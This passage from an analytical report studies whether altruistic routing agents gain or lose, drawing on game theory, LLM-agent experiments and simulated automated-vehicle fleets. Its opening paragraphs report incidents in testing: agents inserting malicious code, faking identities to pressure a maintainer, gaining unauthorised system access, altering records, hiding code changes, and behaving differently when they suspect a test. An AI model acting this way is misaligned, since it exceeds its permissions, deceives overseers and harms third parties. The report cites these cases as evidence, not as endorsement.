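Some evidence from 2026 gives reason for caution. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that AI agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the institute's count of 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two challenges. The agents' attempts failed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm.

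Anthropic also reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during its own tests. It found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations. The fourth, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, was in transcripts of tests with internet access that the scan had missed. In separate case studies, Anthropic described agents that altered records or hid a change to code, though it reported substantial progress on the blackmail scenarios it had tested earlier.

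These incidents are weak evidence of how often a routing agent would break a promise to hold back. The institute ran its tests with safety filters off and on model versions that were not on sale, and Anthropic found very few incidents among many transcripts. But the incidents involved harms much more serious than a delay on a shared link, and the stated principles did not prevent them. B therefore cannot treat a published disposition as a guarantee, particularly if one misunderstanding would raise its cost many times over.

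Outside testers also have to consider that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. According to Upstox, Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 found that such suspicion had a moderate effect and generally made the model more compliant. Anthropic did not think this prevented it from finding important problems. But even a moderate effect matters to B if the θ it faces differs from the one the tester measured.

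### Learning from the traffic

B may be able to measure θ without relying on anyone's account of A's character. On the shared road, A's reaction function has a slope of −(1 + θ)/2. If B adds 0.1 units and holds its traffic there, a selfish A withdraws 0.05, an equal-weight altruist withdraws 0.1, and an A with θ = −1 doesn't move. B can estimate the slope from a few such trials if it can see A's traffic separately from everyone else's and conditions stay the same during them.

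A selfish A can fake this evidence of θ = −1, but only by keeping 0.75 units on the road throughout B's trials. Once B has settled at 0.375, A could lower its cost from 1.219 to 1.184 for one round by cutting back to 0.5625. If B then returned permanently to 0.5, A's cost would be 1.25 in every later round. A therefore does better by keeping up the pretence if each round matters to it at least 53 per cent as much as the one before. While A keeps it up, B cannot distinguish it from an agent that really has the disposition, and both have the same cost.

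All copies of an AI model can contribute to one track record, so B may learn from other operators' encounters with the same model. But those operators may have given it different instructions. A new version may also react differently, so after an update B needs fresh evidence before relying on the old estimate of θ.

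## Experiments with language-model agents

Yao and colleagues had two language-model agents play a Cournot game that is in effect a scaled-up version of the shared-road game. An agent that produces x units earns x(15 − X), where X is total output. Dividing outputs by 10 gives amounts of traffic on the road, and dividing profits by 100 gives savings over the alternative. Selfish agents produce 5 units each at equilibrium, while joint profit is highest when each produces 3.75.

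Both agents ran on Google's Gemini Pro model in separate sessions, so neither could read the other's instructions or reasoning. A coordinating program collected their outputs each round and sent them the result. The profits in the table are calculated from these outputs.

| Round | Agent 1's output | Agent 2's output | Agent 1's profit | Agent 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
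| 2 | 4 | 5 | 24 | 30 |
| 3–4 | 3.75 | 4 | 27.2 | 29 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 |

When agent 1 first cut its output, its profit fell by 1. A selfish agent 2 would have produced 5.5 units in response, leaving agent 1 with a profit of 22, but agent 2 cut its output too. Agent 1 recovered its loss in the next round, and from round 5 it earned 3.1 more per round than at the selfish equilibrium. On the shared road, its cost would have risen from 1.25 to 1.26 and then fallen to 1.219.

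In a single round of this game, the players' choices are strategic substitutes. Over several rounds, these agents behaved as if their choices were strategic complements, which is the condition under which a player can gain by holding back.

### Conditional cooperation

For each round, Yao and colleagues calculated the altruism weight that would explain an agent's output, given what the other had just produced. If x₁ is the agent's output and x₂ is the other's previous output, the weight is

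θ = (15 − 2x₁ − x₂)/x₂.

Agent 1's weight rises from 0 to 0.4 in the second round and reaches 1 by the fifth. An agent with a fixed weight of 1 would have produced only 2.5 in response to an output of 5, and against a selfish opponent its output would eventually have fallen to zero, as on the shared road.

The agents' restraint depended on how the other behaved. In round 6, the experimenters overrode agent 2's choice and set its output at 5.625, the selfish best reply to agent 1's output of 3.75. Agent 1 responded by producing 5, more than the 4.69 that would have maximised its profit and far more than the 1.875 an equal-weight altruist would have produced. When the experimenters then lowered agent 2's output to 2.5, agent 1 went back to 3.75.

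Yao and colleagues explain the retaliation by adding a second weight, which applies to the gap between the two agents' outputs, and found that the agents' written reasoning often appealed to fairness. But a single output per round cannot determine two weights. A patient agent that cared only about its own total profit could also have made the same choices.

The results also depended partly on the instructions. Yao and colleagues print their cooperative prompt only for a second game, in which agents bid for shares of network capacity. In it, they tell agents that everyone gains if all bids fall together, and suggest signalling with a low bid, matching low bids and punishing exploitation. Agents told to maximise only the current round's profit settled at the selfish equilibrium. Those told to maximise total profit over several rounds, without advice on cooperating, changed their choices slowly,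 and their behaviour depended on where they had started.

### Why repetition changes the answer

In a single round, an agent that takes 5.625 when the other takes 3.75 earns 31.6, instead of the 28.1 it would earn by also taking 3.75. In a repeated game, the threat of lasting retaliation can deter selfish players from doing this, as in Alger and Weibull's example. Suppose that each agent takes 3.75 until the other takes more, and then takes 5 permanently. An agent that switches to 5.625 gains 3.5 once but loses 3.1 in every later round. A selfish agent therefore keeps taking 3.75 if each round matters to it at least 53 per cent as much as the one before.

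More patience is necessary in larger groups. With ten firms in the same market, the threshold rises to 75 per cent.

In this game, an agent that concedes first loses 1 if the other agent ignores it, and gains an extra 3.1 for each later round in which both show restraint. With eight such rounds ahead, conceding is worthwhile if the chance of a response is above 4 per cent. An agent risks little if it stops conceding when it gets no response, whereas an unconditional altruist would keep losing.

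If both agents know when the game ends and reason perfectly, cooperation should unravel. Neither has a reason to hold back in the last round, when retaliation is no longer possible, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on. Cooperation between Yao and colleagues' agents unravelled only partly. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in round 9, and in the final round an agent played a selfish best reply of 5.25. Not knowing when the game ends should make cooperation easier, but when the prompt did not give the number of rounds, the agents wavered between short-sighted and long-term play.

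Cooperation also failed in groups that could see only the total output. An agent can work out its own profit from the total, but cannot tell which agents limited their output. This could be a serious obstacle on a shared link, where an operator may be able to measure the delay without knowing whose traffic is causing it.

A large difference between the agents' values of b (15 for both in the example) had a similar effect. On the shared road, this would mean one player's alternative costs more than the other's. Agents with slightly different values still matched each other's output, but beyond a certain gap they switched abruptly to selfish best replies.

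### What agents know about earlier rounds

In Goodyear and colleagues' routing game, 18 agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, each chose a route in each of 40 rounds. On the first network, each of the two routes costs 210 plus 10 for every agent on it, so at equilibrium the agents split evenly and each has a cost of 300. The second network adds a free bridge that creates Braess's paradox. The bridge route costs each agent less than the alternatives whatever the others do, but when all 18 take it, each has a cost of 360.

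Goodyear and colleagues varied only how they described the earlier rounds. Each agent received either the full transcript or a summary, either everyone's routes or only its own, and either its payoff or its regret, meaning how much better it would have done on the best route. The table gives the average number of agents that took the bridge in some of these versions.

| Information about earlier rounds | Agents on the bridge, out of 18 |
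|---|---|
| Full transcript, everyone's routes, payoffs | 4.7 |
| Summary, everyone's routes, payoffs | 10.9 |
| Summary, own route only, payoffs | 15.9 |
| Summary, own route only, regrets | 17.7 |
| Human subjects in an earlier experiment | 14.8 |
| Selfish equilibrium | 18 |

If traffic had stayed constant at the averages in the first row, the mean cost would have been about 298, almost exactly the social optimum. Variation between rounds raised the actual cost, but agents with full transcripts still generally did better on this network than agents with summaries.

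On the network without a bridge, agents with full transcripts did worse than agents with summaries because they crowded onto the same route. In a typical round, only about 15 per cent of them took the less crowded route, compared with about 40 per cent of agents with summaries. At those splits, the average cost is about 344 with transcripts and 304 with summaries. Goodyear and colleagues found agents in the transcripts that reacted only to the last round or followed the crowd by mistake. When the bridge was there, the same errors happened to keep agents off it, and the agents had not become altruistic.

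A real altruist would do badly in the bridge network. If one agent leaves the bridge while the other 17 stay, its own cost rises from 360 to 390 and each of the others saves 10. An agent with θ above about 0.18 would accept that trade, but the bridge remains the best route for every selfish agent, so the altruist gets nothing back in a single round.

Newer models also crowd together. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) studies 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini and choosing between two roads. A road takes 60 minutes if half of them use it and 100 minutes if all of them do. One message named the road that had been less crowded and warned that many drivers might switch to it. Agents that received this message avoided that road, while people given the same warning took it.

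When every agent makes the same mistake, self-interest and concern for others can lead to the same choice. If all 50 agents are on one road, the first to switch roads cuts its own journey from 100 minutes to 21.6 and everyone else's by 1.6 minutes.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports a related failure with a fixed-capacity resource. If four agents share a resource that can serve two and each flips a coin to decide whether to use it, they overload it 31 per cent of the time. The larger language models in the study overloaded it in 72.5 per cent of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8 per cent, but this comparison is rough because the runs also differed in other ways. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) finds that more sophisticated agents can improve or worsen collective outcomes, depending on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents.

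### Groups of cooperative and selfish agents

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents harvest a common stock that regrows. Each agent started with either an altruistic norm, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible while fish were abundant. Agents could punish each other, learn from each other's results and vote on a shared norm. The experiment compared seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, in all-altruistic, all-selfish and mixed groups, with ten runs of up to 50 rounds for each condition.

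When the stock regrew slowly, altruistic groups of the three larger models lasted longer than selfish ones, while groups of smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting norm. When the stock regrew quickly, smaller models often lasted longer with selfish norms, because altruists sometimes caught too little to feed themselves. Under fast regrowth, the choice of model explained 28 per cent of the variation in survival time, while the share of altruists explained only 2 per cent.

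Gupta and colleagues measured how long each group survived and how efficiently it harvested. Both measures describe the whole group, so we cannot tell from them whether the altruists in a mixed group earned less than their selfish neighbours.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, begin with a problem closer to congestion, in which many AI assistants share a rate-limited online service that slows down for everyone if too many use it aggressively. To study such conflicts in a simple form, they had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three games and turn them into code. The prompts asked for either a collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic", or a selfish one. The models produced 9,216 strategies, which played in groups of up to 256 for 20 rounds, with access only to the number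 of players who had cooperated in the previous round.

In one experiment, 512 simulated users copied the model and attitude of others who had earned more. The table shows the final population. Welfare is the total payoff, scaled so that 0 is the worst possible outcome and 100 is the best.

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
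|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a public good | 40% | 65 | 11% | 4 |
| Reaching a threshold to avert a disaster | 18% | 57 | 9% | 23 |
| Harvesting a common stock | 56% | 91 | 19% | 15 |

Willis and colleagues do not list the cooperators' own earnings, but the loss from contributing follows from the rules of the public-goods game. The game doubles each contributed unit and divides the result equally among the group, so a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four and about 3 per cent in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and other users then copy these successful cooperators.

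A contributor can still gain if its partners are strict enough. The collective strategies that Gemini wrote for this game most resembled a strict rule, which is to contribute only if all three other players did so in the last round. Claude's and GPT's were closer to a lenient rule, which is to contribute if at least one other player did. Suppose A's three partners follow the strict rule and contribute in the first round. If A always contributes, it earns 2 per round. If it never does, it earns 2.5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. If the partners follow the lenient rule instead, A earns 2.5 in every round without ever contributing, which is more than the 2 it would earn by always contributing.

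### One cooperator among other agents

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a lone cooperator. They put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in a simulated world with four other models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and three open-source models from the DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen families. The agents saw only their own scores and could not send messages. The prompts did not assign Claude an altruistic role, but it had been the most successful model at keeping shared resources productive when every agent in a team ran the same model.

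In the first game, agents score by collecting apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a river. Claude kept cleaning, even after noticing that another agent never did, and took on a growing share of the work. The mixed group collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team. But Claude scored far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained most.

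The second game resembles the shared road more closely, because any agent can take what another leaves. Apples regrow faster if agents leave some on the trees. Claude soon stopped leaving any, and wrote in one of its notes, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." Its score dropped to the level of the other models, and the group stripped the orchard as quickly as teams without Claude.

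Guo and colleagues compare Claude's score in a mixed group with its score among copies of itself. To find out whether Claude gained by cooperating, we would also need its score in the same mixed group if it had stopped cleaning. It might have collected more apples, or the river might have become so dirty that everyone, including Claude, collected fewer. In the orchard game, Claude gave up its restraint, so the missing result is the score of an agent that kept restraining itself.

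A cooperative agent may also make no difference because the group already cooperates. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a stable group of five agents fishing in a lake, each catching 10 tons a month. When the experimenters replaced one with an agent trained to be prosocial, the newcomer also caught 10 tons and closely followed the others from then on. An antisocial replacement caught 23.3 tons in the first month, and cooperation broke down.

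Agents that can talk can also influence each other through argument. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to argue for cooperation and placed it in a team with four unmodified copies. Two teams of five played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each team debated and voted on its moves. In one version, the teams shared computing hardware and requested either standard or priority access. Adding one trained agent raised the rate of cooperative choices in this version from 38 to 80 per cent. In a version about trade policy, the rate rose only from 32 to 36 per cent.

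Most of the effect came from persuasion. Across the test scenarios, the cooperation rate with one trained agent was 62 per cent when that agent could argue, but 38 per cent when it could only announce its vote. Among copies of another model, one agent trained to argue against cooperation cut the rate from 62 to 13 per cent. Every member of a team receives the same payoff, and Hsing and colleagues report the two teams' combined welfare, so their results do not show what the trained agent itself gained.

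Agents may also overuse a resource that they will need later. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents share a reserve of electricity, and each has instructions to keep its own service running. The paper describes the result as self-defeating overuse and warns of the same problem with computing capacity and rate-limited services. No agent in the paper has instructions to protect the others.

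None of these experiments measures the value of unilateral altruism. That would require running the same agent twice with the same other agents, once selfish and once with a known weight on the others' costs, and comparing its own cost between the two runs. The load-balancing network would be a good test case, because theory predicts a large gain there if the cross link has a high enough cost and the other agent knows about the altruism.

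### From games to deployed agents

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the incentives. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) asked seven models to decide once how much to take from a shared resource. Four players each take between 0 and 30 units, and the reward per unit falls linearly as the total rises, as the saving per unit of traffic does on the shared road. The selfish equilibrium is about 18.4 units each, and the social optimum is 11.5.

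Montero-Porras and colleagues filled in a suggested amount and told the models they could change it. This generally made the models more likely to choose that amount, but the effect depended heavily on the wording around it. A model could follow the suggestion closely in one version and almost ignore it in another that meant nearly the same. The experiment used one-shot choices with reasoning turned off in the GPT models, so agents that reason at length may be less sensitive to wording. Still, an altruism weight estimated from one prompt may not hold when an operator rewrites the prompt.

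A model's behaviour in simple games predicts, to some extent, how well teams of that model perform. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models in six games and then had teams of each model analyse data and write scientific reports on a shared budget. In one game, players can improve their own work by drawing on a common pool, which leaves less for everyone else. Models that drew more heavily in that game produced team reports that were less accurate, less complete and of lower quality, after controlling for model size and benchmark scores.

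Other links were less consistent. Models that took more from a common pool in a different game wrote reports that were less accurate but scored higher on quality. Prompting agents to think about what others know and want made them more cooperative in the games, but in the scientific work it improved only completeness. Every team in the study consisted of copies of one model, so a cooperative agent always had equally cooperative teammates.

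## Simulated fleets of automated vehicles

A fleet of automated vehicles is probably the closest practical case to the games in this report. One operator chooses routes for many vehicles, may control a large share of the traffic, and can measure its vehicles' travel times. The vehicles could be robotaxis, or private cars that all follow the same navigation service. The rest of the traffic usually consists of many human drivers, who learn from experience which route suits them. If the fleet leaves space on a popular road, in theory some of these drivers will move into it.

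### Two routes across a river

Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, simulated 1,000 drivers who cross a river each day by one of two routes. (A CAV is a connected and autonomous vehicle.) Route A is short but has little capacity, and route B is longer but has more. With q_A and q_B vehicles on them, the routes take

5(1 + (q_A/500)²) and 15(1 + (q_B/800)²) minutes.

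Each human driver keeps an estimate of the travel time on each route. After a trip, the driver updates only the estimate for the route taken, giving the new travel time a weight of 20 per cent. Drivers also have fixed personal preferences, often equivalent to several minutes of travel time, and one day in ten they choose a route at random.

After 200 days, a centrally controlled fleet replaces some of the drivers. The operator knows how many humans will take each route that day and assigns its vehicles accordingly, while the humans keep learning. Jamróz and colleagues tested fleet shares from 0 to 100 per cent and measured travel times from day 301 to day 400.

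The fleet has one of five objectives. A selfish fleet minimises its own total travel time. A "social" fleet minimises everyone's, so it is an equal-weight altruist. An "altruistic" fleet minimises the humans' time and ignores its own. A malicious fleet makes the humans' trips as long as possible. A disruptive fleet does the same but puts some weight on its own time, which corresponds to θ = −9.

The table shows average travel times in minutes, with the fleet's time first and the humans' second in each cell. The times are calculated from the model's equations, assuming the humans' estimates have settled. Before the fleet arrives, the average is 15.1 minutes.

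| Fleet's share of traffic | Selfish fleet | Equal-weight fleet | Fleet that counts only the humans' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.2 / 15.3 | 18.1 / 14.6 | 18.1 / 14.6 |
| 50% | 15.2 / 14.8 | 15.9 / 13.7 | 22.2 / 10.4 |
| 90% | 14.9 / 14.0 | 14.9 / 13.7 | 34.2 / 6.7 |

When a fleet makes up a tenth of the traffic, its trips take 28 per cent longer if it is equal-weight than if it is selfish. Jamróz and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where small social and altruistic fleets made their own trips worse while improving the humans' trips. As the fleet grows, the social objective worsens its trips less, while the altruistic objective worsens them far more.

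A very large social fleet has shorter trips than the human drivers it replaced. But this gain comes from central control, since a selfish fleet of the same size does at least as well. When the fleet makes up 90 per cent of the traffic, the calculated trip times of the two types differ by only about 0.02 minutes, because almost all the delay that the fleet causes falls on its own vehicles.

The humans' reactions add to the altruist's loss, as B's did on the shared road. If the humans kept to their old routes, an equal-weight fleet with half the traffic would average 15.4 minutes. But the two sides' choices are strategic substitutes, so as the fleet leaves route A, some humans move there, and the fleet withdraws further. Once both settle, the fleet has taken about 86 vehicles off route A, about 36 humans have moved onto it, and the fleet averages 15.9 minutes.

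How much the fleet loses depends on how the human drivers choose routes. If they cared only about time and estimated it perfectly, both routes would take 16.4 minutes, and human drivers would replace every vehicle that a small altruistic fleet took off route A, so the fleet would lose nothing and help nobody. In the simulation, some human drivers stay on route B although route A is almost four minutes faster, so a fleet vehicle that moves from A to B loses time. This also explains why Jamróz and colleagues found that selfish fleets gain more when the humans' choices are more random.

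Small malicious and disruptive fleets behave much like selfish ones. Large ones can cause oscillations that lengthen everyone's trips, including their own. Both objectives are far more hostile than the mild spite that was advantageous on the shared road, and Jamróz and colleagues did not test mild spite.

In another experiment, drivers could join or leave the fleet based on their expected travel time. The altruistic fleet attracted the fewest users, and the selfish fleet attracted slightly more than the social one. Malicious and disruptive fleets attracted the most, presumably because making trips worse for outsiders gives them a reason to join. In *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos*, Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling (2025) warn of the possible effects on city traffic if operators pursued market share this way.

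### Vehicles that learn their own routes

In the river model, the operator can calculate its best assignment, but vehicles that have to learn by trial and error face a harder problem. A single automated vehicle among human drivers quickly learns its best route with standard methods and barely disturbs the existing equilibrium. When several vehicles learn at once, each one's experiments change the traffic that the others are learning from. Many algorithms then need hundreds of simulated days to find the best routes, or never find them, even on a very simple network.

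Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, using the road network of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. The 1,200 simulated drivers travelled between two origins and two destinations, with three routes for each combination. After 1,000 simulated days, automated vehicles replaced 377 of the drivers. These vehicles trained for 3,000 days while the humans' habits stayed fixed, and then both groups adapted for another 2,000. Each automated vehicle learned separately, without a central controller.

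The table shows how travel times changed from the end of the human-only period to the end of the simulation. A minus sign means shorter trips.

| Objective of each automated vehicle | Automated vehicles | Human drivers | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| "Social" | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| "Altruistic" | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Malicious | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

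The "social" vehicles resemble the selfish ones because they are hardly altruistic. Half of each vehicle's objective is its own travel time, and the other half is the average travel time of all vehicles on the road at about the same time. If that average covers N vehicles, each other vehicle's travel time has only 1/(N + 1) of the weight of the vehicle's own. With 200 vehicles, this relative weight, θ, is about 0.005.

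The "altruistic" vehicles aim to minimise only the average travel time, so they are equal-weight altruists. Their own trips became 23 per cent longer, while the humans' trips became only 0.3 per cent shorter. They also raised the average, which the selfish vehicles lowered. According to Yi and Wei, independent altruists should reach the same equilibria as a central controller if travel times are convex, so the lack of a controller does not by itself explain why the average rose.

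More likely, the vehicles did not learn to pursue their objective. Akman and colleagues report that the vehicles' rewards improved less steadily with this objective than with any other. One vehicle's route barely changes an average over many trips, so each vehicle gets little information about which route was better for the group. The 23 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of the loss altruism would cause if the vehicles had learned it well.

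Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, gave each vehicle a clearer signal. After each simulated day, they reran the traffic without that vehicle, keeping all other routes fixed, and added up the difference in everyone else's travel time. The vehicle then learned to minimise its own time plus a weight, β, times the delay it had caused. The rerun's result does not depend on the vehicle's own route, so β works exactly like θ.

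In their model of Ingolstadt, Germany, about 414 of the 1,035 vehicles are automated. The table shows how much time each group saves compared with the period before automation. A negative figure means longer trips.

| Vehicles with θ = 0.1 | Time saved by these vehicles | Time saved by selfish automated vehicles | Time saved by human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.74% | −1.66% |
| All automated vehicles | 3.79% | – | −1.06% |
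| A random tenth of them | 3.45% | 3.78% | −1.60% |
| The most influential tenth | −0.18% | 4.21% | −1.50% |

In Ingolstadt, the automated vehicles save 0.05 percentage points more time if all are slightly altruistic, with a weight of 0.1, than if all are selfish, but the standard deviation between runs is about 0.7 points. Doubling the weight to 0.2 reduces their saving by 1.3 points, leaving them worse off than if they were selfish. Psarou and colleagues found a similar effect from slight altruism in a model of Provins, in France.

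The human drivers stop learning when the automated vehicles arrive, so even if the small gain is real, it did not come from the drivers responding to the vehicles' restraint. Each automated vehicle counts the delay it causes to the other 413 as well as to the humans. A small weight on others' delay therefore gives the vehicles some of the benefit of belonging to one selfish fleet.

The random tenth is closer to a test of lone altruism. These vehicles save 3.45 per cent, compared with an average of 3.74 per cent when all automated vehicles are selfish. This loss is also small compared with the variation between runs, but it is in the direction theory predicts for substitutes.

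The most influential tenth are the vehicles whose route choices most affect total travel time. With θ = 0.1 they save nothing, while the other automated vehicles save more than before. The table may overstate how much they lose by being altruistic, since vehicles on such critical routes might also save less than average when selfish. Still, a designer who makes only these vehicles altruistic to save computing time may be putting the burden on a few passengers.

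### Keeping a road from jamming

The altruists clearly gain as a group in one of the earliest studies of altruistic fleets, *Altruistic Autonomy* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2018). The paper assumes that some users of automated cars would accept a slower route, perhaps in exchange for a cheaper ride. Each user has a limit, which is the longest trip they would accept as a multiple of the time on the quickest route. A user with a limit of 1.2 accepts a trip up to 20 per cent longer. Unlike θ, this limit does not depend on how much the sacrifice helps others.

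The simulated roads can jam. All cars travel at full speed until the flow reaches a maximum. If more cars enter, traffic slows and fewer get through per second. Automated cars can follow each other more closely than human drivers can, which raises the maximum flow.

In one simulation, two roads take 90 and 226 seconds to drive when traffic flows freely. Half the cars are human-driven and half are automated, and together they slightly exceed the shorter road's capacity. In a bad selfish equilibrium, both roads jam and the average trip takes 495 seconds. In the best selfish equilibrium, only the shorter road jams, slowing until it takes as long as the other, so every trip takes 226 seconds.

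Suppose the users of automated cars accept trips up to 2.5 times as long as the quickest. A planner can then send about 28 per cent of them down the longer road, enough to keep the shorter one flowing. The average trip time falls to 114 seconds, less than a quarter of the worst figure. About half of this fourfold improvement comes from moving to the better selfish equilibrium, and the rest comes from altruism.

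The altruists also gain. The reported split of traffic implies average travel times of about 129 seconds for the automated cars and about 90 seconds for the human-driven cars. Even the cars on the longer road take 226 seconds, the same as in the best selfish equilibrium.

Bıyık and colleagues also show that the gain has no upper limit, even if the altruists accept only a slightly longer trip. Suppose there are three roads, each slower than the one before. The first has just enough capacity for the human drivers, and the second just enough for the automated cars. If the automated cars stay on the second road, both roads flow freely.

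Selfish users would leave the second road for the slightly faster first one and jam it. The first two roads could then no longer carry everyone, and at equilibrium every trip would take as long as on the third road. The altruists stay on the second road and so avoid that delay, however long the third road is.

These results concern a whole group of altruists. In the two-road example, a user on the longer road could save more than two minutes by switching, as long as few others did too. A selfish company that owned all the automated cars and wanted to minimise their average travel time would choose the same split as the planner, because a jam on the shorter road would slow its own cars. As with the Braess fleet, concern for outsiders does not increase the gain.

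Bıyık and colleagues looked for the best equilibria but left open how a planner would reach them. If the shorter road has already jammed, the planner would have to clear it before any altruist benefited.

### Finding a fleet in traffic counts

Human drivers can respond to the traffic they meet without knowing that a fleet exists. But a city that wants to regulate fleets, or a rival operator that wants to know who is holding back, needs to tell fleet vehicles from the rest. Jamróz and Kucharski (2025), in *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games. Part I*, asked when traffic counts are enough to do this. In what they call the inverse fleet assignment problem, a city knows the fleet's size, its objective and the total traffic on every route, and wants to work out how many fleet vehicles are on each one.

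Under mild conditions on travel times, they proved that at most one answer fits the counts if the fleet weights its own time more than the humans' time. For a fleet that gives its own time positive weight, this means θ is below 1. If θ is 1 or more, several answers may fit.

The shared road shows why. Suppose that an observer knows A's θ and the total traffic on the road, X, but cannot tell A's traffic from B's. Since b = X − a, A's reaction function becomes

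(1 − θ)a = 1.5 − (1 + θ)X.

If A is selfish and X is 1, then a must be 0.5. If θ is −1, then a is 0.75 whatever the total. But if θ is 1, the left side is zero for every value of a, so the equation only determines that X is 0.75. That total is the same whether A has no units on the road and B has 0.75, or each has 0.375. An equal-weight altruist cares only about the total, so its own share can't be inferred from it.

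Jamróz and Kucharski also give an example with a fleet that ignores its own travel time. Three separate routes carry 30, 30 and 40 cars, and 30 of these cars belong to the fleet. To avoid slowing the humans down, the fleet takes one of the 30-car routes for itself. The number of cars on each route doesn't depend on which 30-car route the fleet takes.

This limit may not matter much to a city looking for harmful fleets, because the method works for selfish, disruptive and malicious ones. It matters more to a cooperative fleet that wants others to recognise its restraint. Yao and colleagues' language-model agents had the same problem when they could see only total output. To be recognised, the fleet would have to publish its routes or let someone else track its vehicles.

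The theorem also assumes that the city knows the operator's objective. If an operator misstates it, the city will generally infer the wrong routes for the fleet's vehicles. For example, if A has θ = −1 and B is selfish, the total on the shared road is 1.125 units. A city that believes A is selfish would calculate that A has 0.375 units there and B has 0.75, when A actually has 0.75 and B has 0.375.

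### What the simulations leave out

Most of these models keep the number of trips and their starting points and destinations the same from day to day. On a real road, faster traffic may attract new drivers, who would take up some of the space that an altruistic fleet leaves. The fleet would still lose time, but the existing drivers would benefit less.

The assumptions about the operator may matter as much. In the river model, the operator perfectly predicts the humans' choices each day but ignores how its own choices will affect theirs later. Jamróz and colleagues expect fleets to have more ways to gain in real networks than in their two-route model, although real operators will have less precise information.

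An operator that looked further ahead could act as a selfish leader. Jamróz and Kucharski show that such a leader's best strategy may be to switch between routes at random, which they expect would cause chaos in traffic. This leader would benefit from being unpredictable from day to day, whereas the leader on the shared road needed B to know exactly how much traffic to expect.

None of these simulations includes a second fleet. Individual human drivers have no reason to respond to a fleet's restraint by holding back, but another large operator might. Two fleets with nearly full roads and a slow detour between them would be the traffic version of the load-balancing network.
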